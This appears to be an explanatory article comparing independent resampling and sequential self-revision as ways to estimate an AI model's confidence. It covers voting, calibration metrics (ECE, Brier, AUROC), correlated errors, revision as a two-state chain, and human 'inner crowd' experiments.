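# Independent resampling and sequential self-revision as sources of AI uncertainty estimates

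## What are the two ways of turning repeated answers into a confidence estimate?

Independent resampling and sequential self-revision both use an AI model's repeated answers to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, without needing access to the model's internal workings. In independent resampling, a user asks the model the same question several times, each time in a new conversation with no earlier answers visible, and counts how often the answers agree. In sequential self-revision, the user stays in one conversation and asks the model to reconsider one or more times, with its earlier answers visible. Both methods produce an "inner crowd", which means several estimates of the same thing from one mind or model.

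*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system with a usable confidence score can withhold its least certain answers or ask a person to step in. Such scores matter most in scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that their overseers cannot fully check, because overseers can use them as a warning and direct scarce expert time to the answers most likely to be wrong.

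### How a model arrives at an answer

For example, *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) included this question in a test of eight language models: what is the 50th decimal digit of pi? The answer is 0. The figures below for this question are invented to show the arithmetic.

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. The probability of a whole reply y of n tokens to a question x is the product of the steps:

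p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Since each step is a draw, the same question can get different replies. How much they differ depends on a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before converting the logits to probabilities, and so, as *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) explains, T controls how peaked or flat the probabilities are. Suppose the model is about to write the digit, and the only serious candidates are 0, 1 and 5, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of 0 rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and drops to 51% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100%, and asking again should produce the same reply, although Anthropic's *Migration guide* for its Claude models warns that a temperature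 of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

Users of some commercial models can no longer adjust the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. An overseer of such a model has to work with the spread of answers produced at the provider's fixed temperature.

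A reply also depends on the context, which is all the text the model reads before writing, including instructions, the question, and any earlier turns of the conversation. A fresh context contains the question but nothing the model has already said about it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this to measure a model's confidence without any memory of its first judgment, which is impossible with people. A fresh context doesn't change the model's training, though, so ten fresh samples can share a bias, just as ten independent rolls of a loaded die do.

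### Independent resampling

In the notation of Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, each of the n samples comes from the same distribution given the same prompt c, and no sample conditions on another:

y⁽ⁱ⁾ ~ p(· | c), for i = 1, …, n

Put the pi question to the model in ten fresh contexts. Say that six replies give 0, three give 1 and one gives 5. The most common answer is 0, and the usual confidence score is the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most common answer, here 0.6. Many papers call this score self-consistency. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it for K samples with answers aᵢ and most common answer â as

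SC = (1/K) × (number of samples with aᵢ = â)

The agreement rate estimates how often this model, at this temperature, would answer 0. Unlike the probability of a single reply, it counts every reply that gives that answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, notes that the same answer can be written in many forms, so the probability of one form is only part of the answer's probability. Counting matching replies is trivial when the answer is a digit, but when answers are in free prose, someone must first decide which replies mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely answers spread over different meanings, depends on this step.

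An agreement score of 0.6 does not mean that 0 has a 60% probability of being correct. In the temperature example, lowering T from 2 to 0.5 would raise the expected agreement from about 51% to 87% without changing the correct answer. The score is also coarse, since five samples of a two-way choice can produce only three agreement rates (3/5, 4/5 and 5/5). In *SCOPE* (2026), two fairly small models judged which of two outputs was better, and agreement across five samples did no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones in five of six comparisons. The score also describes the question more than any one reply. Partly for that reason, and partly because of their cost, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) left sampling methods out of a comparison of 80 models.

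An overseer can get a second score from the same ten samples by asking the model to state in each one, in words or numbers, the probability that its answer is right. This is called verbalized confidence. Del and colleagues average it over the samples that gave the most common answer. In the example, the score is the average of six stated confidences, and the four from samples that gave 1 or 5 are ignored.

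### Sequential self-revision

In sequential self-revision, the user asks the pi question once and then follows up in the same conversation. The model answers 1 and states a confidence of 75%. When the user asks it to check its work, it changes the answer to 0, with 80% confidence. The user asks again, and it stays with 0, with 90% confidence.

In sequential self-revision, each answer after the first comes from a different distribution because the prompt now contains the earlier answer and perhaps a critique of it. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) describe a common version, Self-Refine, in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*. The model writes a critique of its current answer, then uses the critique to revise that answer. The user can repeat this cycle any number of times.

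Sequential self-revision yields two kinds of score. One is stability across rounds, the share of revision requests that leave the answer unchanged, which is one in two here. The other is verbalized confidence before and after revision, which rose from 75% to 90%. These figures refer to different answers, so the rise does not mean the model became surer of its first answer. The model also had more text to draw on when it gave the second figure, including the first answer and whatever it wrote about it.

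That extra text is why revision scores should be treated with some care. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites work showing that chat-trained models are markedly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Kumaran and colleagues observed a related effect in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview called choice-supportive bias, in which a model is more confident in an answer because it sees that it has already chosen it. An answer that stays the same through four rounds may also do so because the model is stuck, not because the answer is correct. Rance and colleagues ran three revision-type methods, one of which also kept several answers in play at once, on three models and three sets of mathematics and game problems. Within the first four states, 53.8% of the runs settled into a set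 of answers that they were unlikely to leave. When two runs on the same problem had both settled, in 15.4% of cases one was in a set where every answer was wrong and the other was in a set with at least one correct answer.

Both procedures come from research on test-time computation, which means using more computing power while a model answers, instead of while it trains, to get a better answer. For example, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compares parallel attempts, from which a vote or a further selection step picks one, with a procedure that critiques an answer and then revises it. Someone who wants a confidence estimate uses the same procedures but keeps the losing votes and abandoned drafts, which are discarded when the aim is only a better answer.

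The two procedures have also become less distinct than their definitions suggest. Del and colleagues note that a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, may explore and discard several candidate solutions within a single sample. Anthropic tells developers to delete instructions to self-check when they move to Claude Opus 5, because that model verifies its work without being told to. Ten fresh samples from such a model still count as independent resampling, since each is generated without access to the others, but each may include some self-revision.

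### Two procedures that look similar

Repeating a question differs from asking a model to revise its answer. Vo and colleagues put each question to a model in 30 separate conversations, then 30 times in a row in one conversation, with the same wording and no request to reconsider. Asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations and about 10% of the time in the continuous one. This makes sense for a random digit, because the earlier answers show which digits have been underused. But the share of GPT-4o's top answer also fell on hard factual questions, from 0.68 to 0.39. A model may vary its replies because the repetition seems to call for something new, so low agreement within one conversation is hard to interpret as doubt.

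Asking for several candidates in one reply, perhaps with a probability for each, can also be mistaken for one of these two methods. Later candidates depend on earlier ones, so they are not independent samples, and the model is not asked to correct anything. Troshin and colleagues, who call this enumeration, tested it on grade-school mathematics with Qwen3 models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, enumerated solutions varied far more in wording than independent samples but contained slightly fewer distinct final answers (1.04 per question against 1.13), though the model also produced fewer usable solutions that way. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, reviews mixed results for this kind of prompt. Asking GPT-4 for four candidates with probabilities brought its stated confidence closer to its actual success rate on two sets of questions and further from it on a third. With a 3-billion-parameter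 Llama model on trivia questions, Hobelsberger and colleagues found that agreement among five outputs from one call was as good at ranking answers as agreement among five separate runs, but matched the actual success rate less closely.

### How to judge a confidence score

Any confidence score needs testing on questions with known answers. The test can measure calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right, or discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

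A score is calibrated if, among answers with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin Bₘ, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

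A calibration error of zero is perfect. In one of the worse cases that Hobelsberger and colleagues recorded, the small Llama model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on mathematics problems and got 65% of them right. Agreement rates can overstate or understate accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which tested models that grade other models' work, found that agreement was overconfident for judges from the Llama family and underconfident for Qwen 32B. Calibration error was highest at a temperature of 0 and, for most models, lowest at 0.7.

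Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out a weakness of ECE: a score that simply repeats the model's overall accuracy for every question gets a value near zero while being of no help with any single answer. The Brier score avoids this. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

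A lower Brier score is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the verbalized confidence of 15 leading models, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. For agreement rates, more samples generally lower the Brier score by reducing noise. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), going from five samples to ten lowered it from 0.123 to 0.112 for one small open model on one benchmark. The exception is a question on which the model's most frequent answer is wrong, because extra samples then only give a more precise estimate of a misleading agreement rate.

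AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Selective answering is a related but more practical test that withholds the answers with the lowest confidence and measures how accurate the rest are.

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a model answers ten different questions, five of them correctly, with these confidence scores:

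| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The right answer has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.96. Withholding the lower-scoring half raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. But the average confidence is 94.7%. With bins ten points wide, all ten answers fall into one bin, so ECE is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, about 0.45. The Brier score is 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer 50%. Giving every answer 50% would also bring ECE to zero, but AUROC would be 0.5 and the scores would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

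Researchers disagree about which failing matters more. Del and colleagues report only AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement comes in coarse steps, so either may rank answers well even when its numbers are off. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. Which failing matters more depends on how the overseer uses the score. An overseer with time to check 20 answers out of 100 needs a good ranking and can ignore the scale, while one deciding whether to act on a single answer needs a score close to the probability that the answer is correct. Someone who knew the outcomes in the table could correct its scale by replacing every score of 94% or more with 83% and the rest with 0%. This would lower the Brier score to 0.083, but with only ten answers, most of that gain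 would be luck.

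## Which errors can repetition cancel?

Asking again helps only with the part of an error that changes from one answer to the next. Statisticians call that part noise, and they call the part that stays the same bias. Suppose a user asks a model many times for the length of a river that is 2,850 km long. (The figures are invented.) The answers average 2,950 km, with a standard deviation of 60 km around that average. The bias is 100 km and the noise is 60 km, and the average squared error of a single answer is the sum of their squares:

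error = bias² + noise² = 100² + 60² = 13,600

Suppose a model's distance estimates all share an error of 100 km, and each also has independent random noise of about 60 km. The typical error of a single answer is then √(100² + 60²), or about 117 km. Averaging ten independent answers divides the squared noise by ten, which reduces the typical error to √(100² + 360), or about 102 km. Averaging more answers cannot bring it below 100 km, because every answer contains the shared error.

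In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) drew 320 samples from OpenAI's o4-mini for each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options in groups of up to 32 samples. The variance, which is the noise squared, fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change. With squared error, a plain average always leaves the bias unchanged, but some other ways of averaging do not. For other error measures common in classification, Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) proved in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that even a plain average of probabilities can change the bias, and in their experiments averaging reduced it.

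Hägele and colleagues also measured what share of a model's error is noise. In all their settings, the share rose with the length of the model's reasoning, which suggests that repetition helps most on questions that take long reasoning. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects to the measure. When each sample is a single answer and the most common answer is right, the formula counts all the error on that question as noise, even if errors are rare. Questions that a model gets wrong in every sample lower its share. A high share can therefore mean that a model is usually right rather than erratic. The objection matters less here, because a vote removes the error on exactly those questions where the most common answer is right.

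### Averaging estimates that go wrong together

Dividing the squared noise by n is correct only if the estimates stray independently. Let each of n estimates have variance s², and let every pair have correlation r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they move in step. The variance of the sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of r·s². Dividing the sum by n gives the average, so its variance is

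Var(average) = [n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[1 + (n−1)r] / n

As n grows, the variance of the average of n estimates, each with variance s² and pairwise correlation r, approaches r·s² instead of zero. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for groups of AI models that vote on an answer. Any bias that the estimates share adds further error, as in the formula for the error of a combined prediction in the review *Ensemble deep learning* (2021): bias² + variance/n + (1 − 1/n) × covariance.

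It is often easier to think in terms of an effective number of estimates, which is how many independent estimates would give an average with the same variance. Independent estimates would give s²/m, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

m = n / [1 + (n−1)r]

With r = 0.6, ten estimates are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. The limit is 1/r, so no number of estimates is worth more than 1.7. The second estimate adds 0.25 of an independent one, and the next 98 together add about 0.4. The same calculation applies across different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones.

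### Why independent samples still share mistakes

This formula applies to fresh samples even though they are independent once the model and the prompt are fixed. Across a set of questions, their errors are correlated because all the samples for a given question come from the same biased distribution.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. On 50 of them, every sample has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 50 it has a 30% chance, so the model is right 60% of the time overall. If someone knows which kind of question the model is answering, seeing a right sample doesn't change their estimate for the next one, which is still 90% or 30%. An overseer usually doesn't know, so a right sample makes it more likely that the question is one the model is good at, and the chance that the next sample is right rises to 75%. After a wrong sample, it falls to 37.5%. The difference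 between these two chances, 0.375, is the correlation r.

The same number comes out of the law of total variance, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied to repeated runs of language models on test questions. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of a single score splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

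In the example, the variance of 0.24 splits into 0.09 and 0.15. Repeated sampling averages away the 0.15, but the 0.09 stays because the model is better at some questions than at others. This 0.09 is also the floor r·s² of the previous formula, since 0.375 × 0.24 = 0.09. It can be called bias when looking at a single question, or correlated error when looking at the whole set. Here 25 samples per question are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones.

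Real models have correlations in this range or above it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use. That would cap the effective number of independent samples at 3.3 for the lowest correlation and 1.3 for the highest. The correlation depends on the questions as much as on the model, and mixing very easy and very hard questions raises it. When people guess repeatedly, their memory of earlier guesses is a further source of correlation.

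### What a majority vote can and cannot do

When answers are choices rather than quantities, the usual way to combine them is a vote. The classic result on majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions: there are two options, every voter picks one, the votes are statistically independent, and each voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises from each odd number of voters to the next and approaches certainty.

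For 25 samples the majority is right if at least 13 of them are. Adding up the probabilities of those outcomes gives

P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) · pᵏ · (1−p)²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 13, …, 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of 25. At p = 0.6 this is about 85%. But if each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and a larger vote makes matters worse:

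| Samples | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A larger vote is more likely to select the answer the model favors, whether or not that answer is right. With more than two options, a right answer can win with less than half the votes, such as 40%, if the wrong votes are scattered so that no other answer gets as many.

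A model's average accuracy is a poor predictor of a vote's accuracy. On the 100 questions above, a single sample is right 60% of the time, and the formula with p = 0.6 gives 85% for a vote of 25. The vote is actually right only 51% of the time, less often than a single sample, because it gets nearly all of the first 50 questions right but only about 2% of the others. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a correlated vote by a bell curve, with the effective number of votes in place of n. With 2.5 effective votes, this gives 63%, which is still too high because the share of right samples per question clusters around 90% and 30% instead of following one bell curve.

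The same difficulty affects any attempt to turn a vote count into a probability. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right when it leads by d votes:

P(right | lead of d) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵈ)

With 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of cases that split 8–6. If each voter were right 30% of the time, an 8–6 majority would be right in 15.5% of cases. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that taking the majority is the best possible rule when each voter's chance of being right is above one half and the two options are equally likely beforehand. But an overseer cannot learn from the samples whether that chance is above one half, because the same answers can occur either way. Finding out requires questions with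 known answers, or other outside evidence about where the model tends to go wrong.

### Revision as a chain with two states

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe sequential self-revision as a chain in which the current answer is either right or wrong. They use two numbers from their earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). CL, the confidence level, is the chance that the model keeps a right answer when it revises. CS, the critique score, is the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. If A(t) is the accuracy after t rounds, then

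A(t+1) = CL·A(t) + CS·(1 − A(t))

Say that a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, with CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.20. In the first round it spoils 3 of the 60 right answers and repairs 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 65%. The next round brings it to 68.75%, and after five rounds it is about 75%. The process settles where repairs and losses balance:

limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80

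Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by CL − CS, here 0.75. The starting point does not affect the limit, so a model with the same CL and CS that began at 90% would drop to 87.5% after one round and keep falling toward 80%.

Revision is therefore most likely to harm models that are already accurate. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that, for revision to break even, the share of wrong answers it repairs must be 3 times the share of right answers it spoils at a starting accuracy of 75%, and 19 times at 95%. If a model that is right 95% of the time spoils more than about 5% of its right answers, revision lowers its accuracy even if it repairs every mistake.

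Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the answers that revision repaired and spoiled for 29 models with downloadable weights. The table gives three of the cases. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a text. The limits follow from Zhang's counts, assuming that the repair and spoiling rates would stay the same in later rounds.

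| Model and test | Start | CL | CS | After one revision | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 86% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 88% | 87% |

The small Llama model changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. The large model lost accuracy despite a much better CL because its initial accuracy was above its limit.

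### How well the chain fits measured revisions

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight sets of questions. They estimated the starting accuracy, CL and CS from a single round of revision and used these to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the actual results, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. They also artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. When they prompted the same model with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round toward a limit below its starting point, as the theory allows.

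This is encouraging but limited evidence. The paper plots the fit but gives no numerical measure. Its experiments cover only some of the 64 combinations of model and question set, and the models are now old. The setup also favored the theory, because each revision prompt contained only the latest answer. In an ordinary conversation the model reads all its earlier answers, and a fourth request to reconsider may not have the same effect as the first.

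Other studies give reason to doubt that CL and CS stay constant. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became worse at recognizing their correct answers over successive rounds and changed more of them to wrong ones, which means that CL fell. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), models also changed more right answers to wrong ones in later rounds on open-ended questions, while on multiple-choice questions they rarely changed a wrong first answer. Accuracy generally leveled off after one or two rounds. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes and found that those after the first revision added almost no information. In the worked example, by contrast, the first round brings only a quarter of the eventual gain.

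CS can also fall simply because the model fixes its easy mistakes first. Even if the rates for each question stayed constant, the remaining wrong answers would be harder to fix. Reitich found a related problem when one model solved arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solution. Rates pooled over five difficulty levels predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of levels was the same, but 7.1 points when the new problems all came from one level. The two-state chain is probably best used to predict a round or two ahead on similar questions, with its limit as a rough guide.

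### Moving the answer and confirming it

Revision can raise or lower a model's chance of a right answer, whereas drawing more fresh samples leaves it unchanged. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from revision by an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A majority vote over 128 independent samples failed on nine of the problems. A vote over 64 separate chains, each checking and revising its answer for up to 80 rounds, solved five of those nine, including one that none of the 128 samples had got right. Across all 60 problems, revision also raised the average accuracy of a single run, from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems. Revision used roughly 10 million tokens of reasoning for one of the hard problems, but voting on any number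 of fresh samples would probably not have helped with a question on which the model favored a wrong answer.

As confirmation, on the other hand, a revised answer is worth less than a fresh one, because it leans on the answer before it. Consider a single question with constant CL and CS, and a chain that has run long enough for the chance of a right answer to have settled at its limit. If the current answer is right, the next is right with probability CL, and if it is wrong, with probability CS. The difference, k = CL − CS, is the correlation between neighboring answers, just as the gap between 75% and 37.5% was the correlation between fresh samples earlier. Two rounds apart the correlation is k², and j rounds apart it is kʲ. Adding up these correlations for a long run of n answers gives

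Var(average) ≈ (s²/n) × (1 + 2k + 2k² + 2k³ + …) = (s²/n) × (1+k)/(1−k)

so the run carries about as much information as n(1−k)/(1+k) independent answers. With CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.20, k is 0.75 and the factor is one seventh. Seventy successive revisions are worth about ten independent draws from the settled chain. In short runs the loss is a little smaller, and ten revisions are worth about two.

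The difference also appears in the most common case, where the model repeats its answer. Suppose a question has two options, the first answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model keeps that answer through four requests to revise. The model would keep a right answer through all four requests with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, and a wrong one with probability 0.80⁴, or 41%, so the chance that the answer is right rises only from 60% to 75%. If four fresh samples agreed with the first answer instead, and each had its own 60% chance of being right, the figure would be 88%. That advantage depends on the model being equally reliable on every question. On the 100 mixed questions, where the model is right 90% of the time on one half and 30% on the other, five matching fresh answers would be right only 78% of the time.

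## What do second guesses by one person show?

When many people estimate the same quantity, the average of their estimates is usually closer to the truth than a typical individual estimate. At an English livestock show in 1906, about 800 visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The mean of their guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Psychologists have since tested whether averaging several guesses by one person has a similar benefit. In some experiments, people guess again with their earlier guess in view, which resembles sequential self-revision. In others, they guess again weeks later, which is closer to independent resampling, although people never completely forget their earlier guess.

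### Asking again at once or three weeks later

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler published the best-known experiment in 2008 as *Measuring the Crowd Within*. They asked people eight general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States (about 30% at the time). Then they unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each question. One group of 255 people guessed again immediately, and another 173 people did so three weeks later.

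Averaging the two guesses reduced the error in both groups. The 95% interval for the reduction was 2.5–10.4% in the immediate group and 11.6–20.4% in the delayed group. Second guesses were worse than first ones, which suggests people had not looked up the answers in between.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, after publicly registering their plan (*Measuring the crowd within again*, 2014). They wanted a 95% chance of detecting the benefit of averaging if it was as large as earlier studies suggested. Their *Corrigendum* (2015) raised the minimum group sizes for this to 452 and 61, but the actual groups of 471 and 140 were still large enough. The table gives the mean squared error in both experiments, in squared percentage points.

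| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average was more accurate than either single guess in every row, but the gains were modest. In Vul and Pashler's immediate group, the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) fell from 23.6 percentage points for the first guess to 22.5 for the average.

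Steegen and colleagues did not find that waiting made averaging more useful than relying on the first guess. The improvement was 48 points without a delay and 50 with one. The figures in the table suggest why. If E₁ and E₂ are the squared errors of the two guesses and C is the average product of their errors, then

squared error of the average = (E₁ + E₂ + 2C) / 4

Solving for C and dividing it by √(E₁E₂) shows how much error the two guesses share, on a scale where 1 means the second guess repeats the first one's errors exactly and 0 means the errors are unrelated. For Vul and Pashler, the result is 0.70 without a delay and 0.55 with one. For Steegen and colleagues, it is 0.80 and 0.69. The delayed guesses shared less error in both experiments. But in Leuven, the second guesses were 14% worse than the first after three weeks, compared with 4% worse when given immediately, and this offset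 most of the benefit of sharing less error. The Leuven comparison is also imperfect because the two groups consisted of different students, recruited in different ways.

Vul and Pashler concluded that people draw each guess from an internal range of plausible answers, because averaging a person's two guesses reduced the error. If the first guess used everything the person knew and the second only added random noise of variance v, half of that noise would end up in the average and raise its squared error by v/4. But their explanation is incomplete, because two draws from the same range should be equally accurate, and the second guesses were worse. A second guess seems to add new information but also lose some of what the first guess used.

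### Asking people to doubt their first guess

If waiting makes a second guess more independent, a suitable instruction might do so immediately. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed a method called dialectical bootstrapping. A person assumes that their first guess is wrong, thinks of reasons why, considers whether those reasons imply that it was too high or too low, and guesses again. The two guesses are then averaged. The procedure resembles Self-Refine, but Self-Refine usually keeps only the revised answer.

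The second guess doesn't have to be better than the first for averaging to help. The river from the previous section is 2,850 km long. If someone first guesses 2,950 km, the average beats this guess as long as the second guess is between 2,550 and 2,950 km. The second guess can be up to three times as far off as the first if it falls on the other side of the truth, but has to be closer than the first if it falls on the same side. Guesses on opposite sides of the truth are therefore useful, even if one of them is poor.

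Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. About half then followed the dialectical instruction with their first guesses in front of them. The rest, the control group, guessed again without the instruction and without seeing their first guesses. Averaging a student's two guesses reduced error by 4.1% in the dialectical group and 0.3% in the control group. Averaging a student's guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date in 13.6% of cases in the dialectical group, 7.9% in the control group and 17.6% for two different people. Of the two groups, only the dialectical group had a prize that depended on the better of each pair of guesses, but averaging reduced error by just 0.7% in another control group with the same payment rule.

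White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the data and found no advantage for the dialectical instruction. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the percentage change in error for each question and taken each student's median over the 40 questions. But students in the control group repeated their first guess 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the dialectical group. If averaging helps a student on 17 questions, hurts on 15 and changes nothing on the 8 where the student repeated the first guess, the median change is exactly zero, however large the gains are. The median change was zero for 29 of the 51 students in the control group. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from a starting error of about 131 years.

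Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact and that a measure of accuracy need not exclude it. They accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but noted that two variants of their own measure still showed one. Both variants, however, take a median of changes and so share the original's sensitivity to repeated guesses. White and Antonakis's measure seems closer to what a user of the estimates would care about, which is how far off the final numbers typically are. On that measure, the experiment gives no reason to think that deliberate doubt is better than just asking again.

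Asking people to doubt their first guess can also make a second guess less useful. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine experiments with 8,465 participants, most of whom estimated what percentage of people in a survey had some preference or habit. All participants saw their first guess and had to give a different second one. Before giving it, some had to say whether the first guess was too high or too low. In the first five experiments, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess in 47–55% of cases without this question and in 46–50% with it. The percentage was lower with the question in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

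Gaertig and Simmons explain this by distinguishing two ways of making a second guess. In the first, a person draws a fresh guess from the same internal range. An unusually high first guess will probably be followed by a lower one, so the second guess tends to move in the right direction without any conscious decision. In the second, the person starts from the first guess and decides whether to raise or lower it. Someone who has no idea which is right will choose correctly half the time, and will sometimes move too far even then, so the average of the two guesses beats the first in less than half of cases. In one example, the truth is 55%, the first guess is 62%, and fresh guesses scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging then helps 64% of the time with a fresh guess and 44% of the time with a random adjustment.

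However, people did not always choose a direction at random, and being asked to choose made them more likely to move further from the middle of the scale. In the first five experiments, most true answers were moderate and about three quarters of first guesses were already too extreme, so moving further out did harm. Another experiment included questions with extreme answers, such as the share of people who own a television (95%). On these questions, choosing a direction raised the share of cases in which averaging helped from 53% to 58%, but on questions with moderate answers it lowered the share from 51% to 48%.

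The question also made the two guesses more similar, which could have caused the harm instead. Gaertig and Simmons tested this by asking another group whether 50%, rather than their own first guess, was too high or too low. Their guesses also became more similar, but averaging helped them as often as it helped people who got no extra question. The harm therefore came from having to say which way one's own guess was wrong. For revision, this means that the wording of the request can determine whether a second answer is useful. The best wording depends on the direction in which first answers tend to err, which someone who cannot check the answers does not know.

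### How many people is one person worth?

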